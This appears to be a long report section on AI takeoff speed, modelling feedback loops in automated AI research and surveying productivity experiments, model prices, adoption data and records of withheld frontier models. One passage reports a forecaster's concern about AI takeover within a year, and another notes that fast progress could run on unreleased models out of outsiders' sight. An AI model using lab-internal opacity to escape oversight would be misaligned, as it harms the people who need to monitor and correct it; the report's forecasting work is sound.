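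To allow for this uncertainty, Forethought drew r at random between 0.4 and 3.6, on a logarithmic scale. About 58% of that range lies above 1, which gives the 60% chance of acceleration. If the range were centred on 1.0 instead of 1.2, the chance would be 50%. The 60% therefore reflects Forethought's judgement about r rather than a measured frequency.

### A fast takeoff without acceleration

The August simulations begin when a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies the amount of thinking by 900, but the developer can't run 900 times as many experiments. Forethought therefore assumed that software progress would initially speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

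In the simulations, the developer has about a 60% chance of making more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of making more than ten years of progress in that time. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

The chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one happens to equal the chance of acceleration, but the initial speed-up alone can be enough to produce that much progress. Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing power. With computing power fixed, three years of overall progress therefore takes six years' worth of software progress. At eight times the old pace, that takes nine months, even if the pace never rises again. Ten years of overall progress would take two and a half years, so fitting it into one year requires a bigger initial speed-up or lasting acceleration.

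How long an acceleration could last depends on how far software is from its limits. Forethought estimates, partly by comparing AI training with human learning, that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, and calls this a massive uncertainty. It also assumes that nobody pauses to check new systems for safety or legal risks, so its results describe what could happen if a developer chose not to slow down.

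Training could also delay progress, because the largest models take months to train. In March, Forethought argued that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. After a 30-fold gain, for example, a developer could make the next training run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model. This would weaken each step of the loop, but training runs could get shorter as progress sped up.

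### Loops through other industries

A feedback loop can also pass through fields outside AI software. Better software can help engineers design better chips. Those chips can run more AI researchers, which can write better software. Davidson and colleagues show that growth accelerates in a network of such fields if its combined feedback loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Suppose that each doubling of quality in either software or chips provides enough extra research effort for 0.6 of another doubling in the same field and 0.5 of a doubling in the other. Either field would slow down by itself, because 0.6 is below 1, but together they accelerate, because doubling both makes 1.1 further doublings of both possible. If the effects are unequal, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of effects takes the place of the 1.1.

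Better AI also raises economic output, which pays for more research and more chips, creating a further feedback loop. Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Physical limits would prevent that in reality, but the simulation shows that a little automation outside software can matter. The US economy as a whole had an r of only about 0.3 in Bloom and colleagues' data, so most fields couldn't sustain an acceleration alone. They could still add to one that started in software.

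Cunningham and colleagues expect these wider loops to be slower than the one inside AI research. A lab can test a better training method in days or weeks, while a chip factory takes years to build. The wider loops also depend on customers, because a model that nobody outside the lab uses does little to raise output.

### How the 15% threshold works

Cunningham and colleagues derived the 15% from the way scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index respond to computing power. A model's score rises by about 15 points when its training computing power grows tenfold, or by 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, the condition for acceleration is

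$$r \times u \times 6.5 > 1$$

where u is the proportional rise in research effort that comes from a model one point better. With an r of 1, u must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore have met the condition if switching from one to the other had made its research 15% more productive.

The figure of 9% per point so far is an average over 16 points, so the gain per point may have risen along the way. Suppose AI had made researchers 1.5 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all 16. Productivity would then have risen by about 5% per point in the first half and 13% per point in the second, which is close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the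 move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the standard growth model, enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work AI does with a given amount of computing power.

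Both have to improve quickly for progress to keep accelerating. If AI can do half of a laboratory's research tasks and every task is essential, the staff can leave that half to AI and concentrate on the rest. This at most doubles output, however cheap AI becomes. The limit is tenfold if AI can do 90% of the tasks and a hundredfold at 99%. Tadepalli's main estimate assumes that laboratories can partly make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. This raises the limit to about 6-fold when AI can do half the tasks and about 370-fold when it can do 90%.

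Economists have used similar models for the whole economy. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, for example, write about "weak links", the tasks that hold back production when everything else gets faster.

Better capabilities can't sustain an acceleration without better efficiency either. If AI learns new tasks but doesn't run more efficiently, the laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more work.

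Tadepalli estimated capability growth from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that an AI model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimated that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work that only humans could still do. Counting only the growth that came from better software, he found a return to research for capability of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1.

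The 60% estimate may be too high, because real research includes projects much longer than METR's tasks. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling would automate only about 30% of the remaining work. The capability return would still be about 1.4, so it would fall below 1 only if another estimate were also too high.

The return for efficiency is much closer to 1. The computing power needed for a fixed task fell about 2.5-fold a year while the number of researchers grew about 2.4-fold, and the ratio of the two continuous growth rates gives a return of 1.07. When Tadepalli varied all his estimates at random, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. In another 37%, only the return for efficiency was below 1. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an acceleration, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

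Tadepalli's efficiency return would be lower if he counted growth in computing power as part of research effort, as Cunningham and colleagues do. If effort tripled each year, the return would be about 0.84. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out the chips needed for experiments. The model also never reaches full automation, and it counts AI that surpasses the best human researchers at a task only as an efficiency gain.

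The efficiency return is so close to the threshold that a small error in estimating it can change the result. If the return were about 6% lower than in Tadepalli's main estimate, there would be no sustained acceleration, however fast capability grew.

### Limits on working in parallel

Growth models usually account for duplicated work with a parameter, lambda, but if lambda is above zero, adding researchers always speeds up progress. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit. Engineers won't double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, however many of them there are, because they have to design, install and test one set of changes before they can design the next.

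AI research has similar constraints. Many steps in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and AI researchers have to divide up their work, then share and combine their results. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 20,000 AI researchers but can only coordinate 10,000. The other 10,000 add nothing until the laboratory finds a better way to organize them. Anthropic's agent teams, in which several AI agents work on one project, are an attempt to increase the number that can work together.

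Trammell describes three possible outcomes:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual threshold for r still applies.
- If the ceiling rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself improves, growth still accelerates, only less quickly.
- If the ceiling rises just fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation makes progress faster but doesn't make it keep accelerating.

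If research used to be limited mainly by a lack of researchers, as Trammell thinks, we can't use past data to predict which outcome to expect. He suggests having larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. This would show when extra agents start to repeat each other's work.

Trammell still thinks that automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. Automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the existing ones know. But copies of one model also tend to share the same blind spots.

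### Gains confined to narrow skills

An acceleration could also be limited to a narrow set of skills. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the skills AI needs to improve algorithms from the broader skills useful in the rest of the economy. Developers can train AI most easily on tasks with quick, reliable checks, such as making a program run faster or proving a theorem. AI could therefore become far better than people at these tasks while improving slowly at others, such as managing a building site.

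Even within AI research, uneven progress can end an acceleration. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, half for calculations that AI is good at speeding up and half for calculations it can't improve. If AI makes the first half a thousand times cheaper, the run still costs about $50 million, so it has become only twice as efficient. Measuring only the first half would greatly overstate the gain. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI learns to help with the rest.

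Progress in one narrow area may still spread to others. An AI system that is very good at improving algorithms might find one that lets models learn new jobs from far less data. *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, notes that obstacles usually turn accelerating growth into an S-shaped curve, but that nobody knows when that will happen in automated AI research.

### Forecasts after METR's study of Anthropic

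In November 2026, METR published the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), describes how METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, gaining about 29 points a year on a combined index of tests instead of 15.

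METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If half of the original 15 points came from more computing power, and that half didn't change, AI made software progress about 2.5 times as fast. That would already fall within the 2-fold to 32-fold range that Forethought expected from full automation.

These estimates are uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the overall speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates under other assumptions about the tests' difficulty range from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training computing power couldn't explain the speed-up, but 新智元 notes that the public version of the study omits the evidence for this.

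The study also doesn't show that r is above 1. AI can speed up research even if r is lower, as in the examples where a fast start later fades. To tell whether r is above 1, we would need to see whether the pace of research keeps rising without faster growth in chips and staff.

The study nevertheless changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Until then, its forecasts had moved in both directions:

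- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%.
- In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts only slightly.

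The change in November was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

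Other forecasters reacted to the same study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI taking over within a year and wants a pause, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz adds that many people remain sceptical. These forecasters were responding to one study of one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts.

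Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Like Bostrom's conjecture, it therefore can't be evidence that people won't choose one.

### A takeoff inside the laboratory

Every model in this section includes diminishing research returns, yet the results range from fading progress to runaway growth. Takeoff speed also depends on how much AI adds to research effort, how soon it can do the remaining human tasks, and whether laboratories can coordinate and test its work.

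The fastest of these loops can run entirely on unreleased models, with little direct involvement from customers. Outsiders might then know little about the most capable AI, and sales and adoption figures could look normal while research sped up.

However, developers who need more chips can't ignore customers for long. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even small delays in deployment would reduce revenue and slow the growth of computing power. This would matter less in a software-driven takeoff, which could be far along before the lost revenue led to fewer chips. In the earlier example, the building firm took a year to change how its clerk checked expense claims. In more than half of Forethought's simulations, a developer makes over three years of AI progress in one year.

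## Experiments, prices and surveys: what a better model is worth and how fast it is used

Step 2 of the four-step argument holds only if each improvement in a model is worth its cost to someone. That value was an assumption in the release rule. Researchers have tried to measure it by giving people better and worse models to work with, tracking which models customers pay for, and asking firms what AI has done for them.

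### Small errors in long tasks

As the earlier example of a 100-step job showed, a small gain in accuracy per step can matter a great deal in a long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for a model that gets each step right with probability p. They assume that p stays the same throughout the task, that mistakes are independent of each other, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing H steps is then p^H. If we want the model to succeed with probability s, the longest task we can give it has

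$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. The table applies this formula to four levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy per step | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Each improvement lets these models finish tasks about ten times as long, but on a test of single steps they would gain 9 percentage points, then 0.9, then 0.09. If customers pay for long tasks, as they pay people for their time, the shrinking test gains would wrongly suggest that progress is stopping.

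However, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy is a small gain only in percentage points, since the developer has to eliminate nine out of every ten mistakes. A gain from 99% to 99.1% lengthens the task from 69 steps to 77. That may still be worth having, but we can't use the formula to judge whether it justifies the effort, because the formula doesn't include how hard it is to remove mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues' own experiments show that mistakes are not independent. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as they received one word per turn. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The best of the small models they tested, Qwen3-32B, almost always got the first step right, but within 15 turns its running total was wrong more than half the time. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier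 turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason before they answer did not.

Reasoning models could also do far more steps in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If mistakes were independent, their accuracies per step would be about 99.99% and 99.95%, a difference that would be hard to detect in a short test. Both models date from 2025, and adding up numbers is much simpler than most long jobs.

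A firm may also prefer to pay for checking. If a clerk or a second model finds and fixes nine out of ten mistakes in time, a model with 99% accuracy does as well as an unchecked one with 99.9%.

### Is there a limit to useful intelligence?

In March 2026, the AI researcher François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, conjectured that intelligence has an upper bound. He described it as a "conversion ratio", roughly how efficiently a system turns experience into skill, and such a ratio has a maximum. On this view, increasing intelligence is like making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, and beyond a certain point further improvement hardly matters. Chollet thinks smart people are fairly close to the bound. He expects machines to have other advantages, such as speed and memory, but says people can get many of these from their tools.

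The conjecture is compatible with Sinha and colleagues' formula, in which accuracy per step also has a maximum, 100%, and the length of the tasks a model can complete grows fastest as accuracy approaches it. A bound on intelligence would therefore limit usefulness only if some mistakes were unavoidable. For example, suppose 2% of the steps in a sales job depend on things nobody can predict, such as whether a customer will change her mind. Then even a perfectly intelligent model would fail more than half the time on tasks longer than 34 steps.

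In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in many areas people already perform about as well as an unpredictable world allows. They doubt that AI will meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections.

People were evidently further from the limit in mathematics. In 2026, an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. Chollet could attribute this to speed and memory rather than intelligence, which makes his own conjecture hard to test. His conjecture is also less relevant to step 2 as a result, because a customer who wants a result doesn't care whether it came from intelligence or from speed.

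### Giving workers better models at random

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the economist Ali Merali measured how much people gain from better models. Merali randomly assigned 300 professional translators to use one of 13 models or no AI. They translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and earned a bonus for good work. With a model trained using ten times as much computing power, translators finished 12.3% faster, their grades rose by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and their earnings per minute rose by 16.1%.

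The gains varied greatly between people. Translators who had been slow without AI saved 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase in computing power, while those who had been fast saved 4.9%. The same improvement can therefore be worth paying for to one employer but not to another.

Merali (2025) then ran a second experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did tasks such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier's contract, again with one of 13 models or without AI. They earned $15 per task, or $30 if an experienced professional rated the work at least 5 out of 7.

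Having any model raised base earnings per minute by 81%. Among participants with a model, each year of AI progress reduced the time a task took by about 8%. Ten times more training compute reduced it by about 6%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. On tasks that required tools such as spreadsheets, each year of progress reduced the time by about 5%, which is also not statistically distinguishable from zero. The models could only exchange text with users, so the experiment is a poor guide to the agents that many firms now use.

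Suppose a consultant costs her firm $60 an hour and spends ten hours a week on such tasks. A year of AI progress saves her 8% of that time, or 48 minutes a week, worth $48. If the developer releases a new version every three months, each version adds about $12 a week. The firm gains about $144 over 12 working weeks by adopting a version immediately instead of waiting for the next one. If the consultant has to spend a day adapting to each version, which costs $480, the firm should skip some of them. But if she only has to choose the new model from a menu, even a gain this small is worth taking.

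### The quality puzzle

Merali also had experts grade work that the models did alone. These grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in computing power, and the best models scored above 6. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whether the model was weak or strong. They improved on the weak models' work but made the strongest models' work worse.

Merali's explanation is that people aim for a fixed standard and stop when they reach it. The pay scheme may have encouraged this, since a 7 earned no more than a 5. But a fixed standard can't be the whole explanation, because the average was below 5 and many participants could have earned the bonus by submitting the model's answer unchanged. People may have been unable to recognise work better than their own.

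The result may not hold in general. In the translation experiment, better models did lead to better work. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) also found that people produced better results with more capable models when they wrote outreach messages and invented acronyms. Telling some participants that their model was better than it was, and others that it was worse, made no difference to the quality of their work, but their ratings reflected their expectations more than the model's performance. Customers may therefore benefit from an improvement without noticing it, or pay extra for one that doesn't help them.

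### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Experiments use tasks that researchers choose, but an event in 2026 made it possible to study people's own work. On June 12, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had to suspend access for all customers for 19 days because of a US export control directive. Most programmers who had been using Fable 5 switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software.

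Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 Fable 5 users on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared them with 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The main measure was the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that projects accepted within a week. This share was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

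Hua also studied programmers who switched to newer Claude models at other times in 2026. After five such upgrades, the share of accepted changes was 0.9 points lower, again not a significant difference. The number of accepted changes per week rose by 2.4% relative to programmers who didn't switch, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. The new models had scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro.

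These results are weaker evidence against small gains than the paper's title suggests. The acceptance rate was already about 94% before the upgrades, so it had little room to rise. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, 95% were merged (added to the project) by the programmer who submitted them, and 90% had no approval from any other account, so acceptance mostly shows that the programmer considered the work finished. The weekly count has no such limit, but its confidence interval includes an 8% gain, which is what Merali found for an entire year of progress. Hua's data therefore rule out a large jump in the number of finished changes but not a gain of the size we should expect. They also can't show whether programmers finished the same work in less time.

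Hua's explanation is that most of the work programmers give to AI was already easy enough for the older model. Changes made with the new models didn't have longer descriptions or touch more files, which suggests that programmers didn't give the new models harder tasks. If so, the extra capability didn't make AI more useful to these programmers until they changed what they asked for.

Usage after the suspension is consistent with this. The share of the group's pull requests that named Fable 5 fell from 82% before the suspension to 27% in the two weeks after access returned. Usage limits or the release of another Anthropic model, Sonnet 5, just before then may have kept some users away, but most evidently didn't think they needed the best model for most of their work.

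### Who pays for the newest model

Customers who can do without the newest model have a good reason to wait, because prices are falling quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put this decline at four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

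In their main example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science in January 2025 at a cost of about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the decline at roughly 725-fold. At the average rate, the price would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months. Other estimates also vary with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 25-fold on another. The five benchmarks in Roodman's report cover mathematics, science and games, so the price of ordinary office work may have fallen at a different rate.

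If prices fall 13-fold a year, when a customer should buy depends on how much an answer is worth to them. If an answer costs 30 cents today, a law firm that values it at $5 should buy it now. A firm that values it at 10 cents has to wait about five months, and one that values it at 1 cent about 16 months. All three will eventually use the model's capability, but only the law firm will buy it while it is new.

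Data on actual use show a similar division. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) covers sales through Microsoft's Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Programmers mostly used models close to the best available, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones. Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Yet they accounted for less than 30% of use, so customers also value things that benchmarks don't capture, such as reliability.

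Demirer and colleagues conclude that for many uses, the extra intelligence of the best models doesn't seem to justify the higher price. This is direct evidence against the idea that every gain is worth having for everyone, which would be a stronger version of step 2. But step 2 requires only that each gain be worth having for someone, and it clearly is for programmers.

Customers who do want better models adopt them quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that use of a new model rose rapidly and stabilised within weeks. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly took customers from older versions of Sonnet, while some other successful models took few customers from existing rivals.

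Even customers who delay upgrading eventually move to better models. The newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a later version of Demirer and colleagues' study, in which the median intelligence score of models, weighted by usage, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. Firms were spending some of their savings from lower prices on better models. *State of AI* (2026), an industry study of OpenRouter, found that many users would pay extra for quality and that some models failed to attract users even at prices near zero. However, OpenRouter's customers are mostly technology firms and app developers, so both studies probably overstate how eager other businesses are to upgrade.

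More recent data point the other way. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. The share of AI use that went to the most advanced models fell from about 53% in early August 2026 to 45% in September. Some employers had made cheaper models the default, and Ramp's chief economist said the mid-tier models "are also really good". A few weeks of data can't establish a trend, but the reason for the fall matters because every improvement to a cheaper model reduces the extra value of the best one.

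According to Roytburg, the top 1% of spenders on AI account for about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, and in August they cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%. They still spent about $7,200 per employee per month. The Atlanta Fed (2026) found that American firms expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee in all of 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025. If a few hundred large customers decided that the next improvement wasn't worth the price, developers would find it much harder to recover their research costs.

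Lower prices alone would not make up for this. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when a provider cuts a model's price by 10%, its sales of that model rise by slightly more than 10%, so its revenue hardly changes. This is a short-run estimate, and cheaper AI may attract new uses over several years. But because price cuts add little revenue in the short run, developers have a reason to keep improving their models. Competition from free models gives them another. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were at most about a year behind the most advanced models. A developer that stopped improving its models would therefore soon be selling something that customers could get almost for free.

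### From trying AI to working differently

By late 2024, nearly 40% of American adults under 65 were using AI. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) describes this as faster adoption than that of personal computers or the internet at a comparable stage. But the figure includes occasional users, and the adoption lag ends only when most people who could benefit from AI use it productively.

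By that standard, adoption was still incomplete in late 2026:

- About a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share was over 60%.
- In the third quarter, 53% of American employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).
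- In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

Executives also report small effects. Yotzov and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed thousands of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives may not notice an effect that is small or confined to a few departments, but they would probably notice a large one.

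*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) simulated how much time current models could save on the tasks that make up each American occupation. In 47% of occupations, workers could save substantial time on at least half of their tasks. Apart from the inherent limits of chatbots, the main barriers to saving more were privacy and the need to work with companies' proprietary systems, rather than the models' abilities. A slightly more intelligent model would not remove these barriers.

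### More code, but not much more software

Even where AI adoption is most advanced, increasing output at one stage of work may not increase final output by as much. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

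At the upper end, programmers produced 2.8 times as much code activity but 1.3 times as many releases, so each release involved more than twice as much activity as before. Some of the extra work may have improved the software, which a count of releases would not measure. But someone also has to decide what to build, review and test the code, and persuade people to use it, and faster coding does not shorten these steps.

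This may explain why a marginal capability gain can be valuable in an experiment but not show up in a firm's results. Merali's participants finished a task alone and got paid immediately. In a company, an analyst who finishes her report 8% sooner may just wait longer for her manager to read it.

### Electric motors and other slow technologies

The economist Paul David described a similar delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose rapidly over the next decade.

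The delay was partly due to how factories used the motors. A steam engine drove a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected each machine to it. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft and belts. They saved some fuel, but the larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Owners with a working steam-powered factory had little reason to make these changes until it wore out.

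If AI follows the same pattern, much of the benefit of today's models will come from changes that firms have yet to make, and firms could keep gaining for years even if no better model appeared. Demirer and colleagues write in a later article, quoted in the newsletter *KI ist anders*, that the applications needed to turn models into usable products "remain in their infancy", except in a few industries.

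Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured such delays for 15 technologies in 166 countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer technologies faster. That average measures the time until a country first uses a technology, whereas AI became available almost everywhere within months. The remaining delays for AI are mostly inside organisations, as they were for electric motors in American factories.

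Unlike a motor, an AI model can help a firm adopt it. It can help to write the software that connects it to the firm's systems, train the staff and plan the new way of working. This could make the lag much shorter than 40 years, but managers would still have to agree to the changes, and regulators would still have to approve them in fields such as medicine.

### AI as a normal technology, and the laboratory as an exception

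Narayanan and Kapoor use this history to argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if its capabilities advance quickly. They distinguish between inventing better methods, turning them into products, and changing organisations to use those products. The last step moves only as fast as people and institutions can change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

The surveys support them so far on the economy as a whole. They also support the argument's weaker implication for step 3, that "someone deploys it" can be true within weeks while most of the benefit takes years to arrive. A customer who already buys AI through OpenRouter can switch to a better model by changing a line of code. A hospital using AI for the first time has to protect patients' records, connect the model to its systems and decide who is responsible for its mistakes before it can start.

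But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much less reassuring about takeoff speed, because an AI laboratory that uses its own model avoids most of these delays. Its staff can use the model before customers can, and they know how it works. The barriers Wan and colleagues identified hardly apply, since the company owns the model and the systems it has to connect to. It can also change its procedures without waiting for a regulator or a customer. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is hard to reconcile with a lag of decades inside the laboratory.

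Still, people with immediate access to a model may not be able to delegate much of their work to it. Hua cites a 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, in which more than half said they could fully hand off no more than 20% of their work. Respondents mostly gave Claude tasks that were easy to check or where mistakes would do little harm. Models have improved much since then, but the survey shows that the need to check a model's work can limit how much even the developer's own staff use it.

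## Release records: what AI developers have done with their improvements

Nobody outside a laboratory can adopt an improvement until the laboratory releases it. Step 3 of the argument is that whoever values a gain will deploy it. We can test this by looking at what developers did with models they had already built. They released some at once, delayed some, limited some to selected users, kept some for their own staff and dropped others. Often more than one of these happened to the same model. The table lists the main cases in which outsiders got access late or not at all.

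| Model | What happened | Who decided | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | OpenAI held back the full version | Company | About nine months |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | OpenAI withdrew it from developers | Company | Permanently |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations | Company | About two months, until a version with safeguards came out |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Anthropic suspended it for all customers | US government | 19 days |
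| GPT-5.6 (2026) | OpenAI limited it to about 20 organisations | US government | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | OpenAI paused some of the work and delayed release | Company | 27 days from the first announcement to a phased release |
| Model 2 (2026) | Anthropic used it only internally | Company | No planned end |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | Google gave it first to cybersecurity teams | Company | 13 days |

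### Updates that went straight to customers

Google's small, fast Flash models fit step 3 well because they are the kind of cheap, easily adopted updates that the release rule favours. Google released four of them between May and early September 2026, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash came out three weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most of the models in the table were more expensive to run or more dangerous if misused.

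### From GPT-2 to Mythos

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write plausible paragraphs of text, but released only a weaker version because it feared that people would use the full model to spread misinformation. It published larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. Two computer scientists from Brown University had already published their own copy in August, so OpenAI's restraint kept such a model from the public for about six months.

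Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes the fear about GPT-2 as overblown. According to the article, no developer delayed the general release of another major language model out of fear of social disruption until April 2026, when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview. That model was far better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

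Anthropic gave Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits to more than 40 organisations that maintain important software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Eleven large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined an initiative called Project Glasswing to repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. Landolt and colleagues recommend this head start for defenders in their model.

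Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release models comparable to Mythos Preview in six to 18 months. OpenAI came close in less than three, so Anthropic's restraint gave defenders less time than Graham expected. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% in June on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 74.2% for Mythos Preview. Sol did not build a complete attack on a web browser by itself in OpenAI's tests, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous.

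Anthropic ended the wait even sooner, releasing a new model of the same class in two forms on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, but with filters that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filters activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, went only to selected partners.

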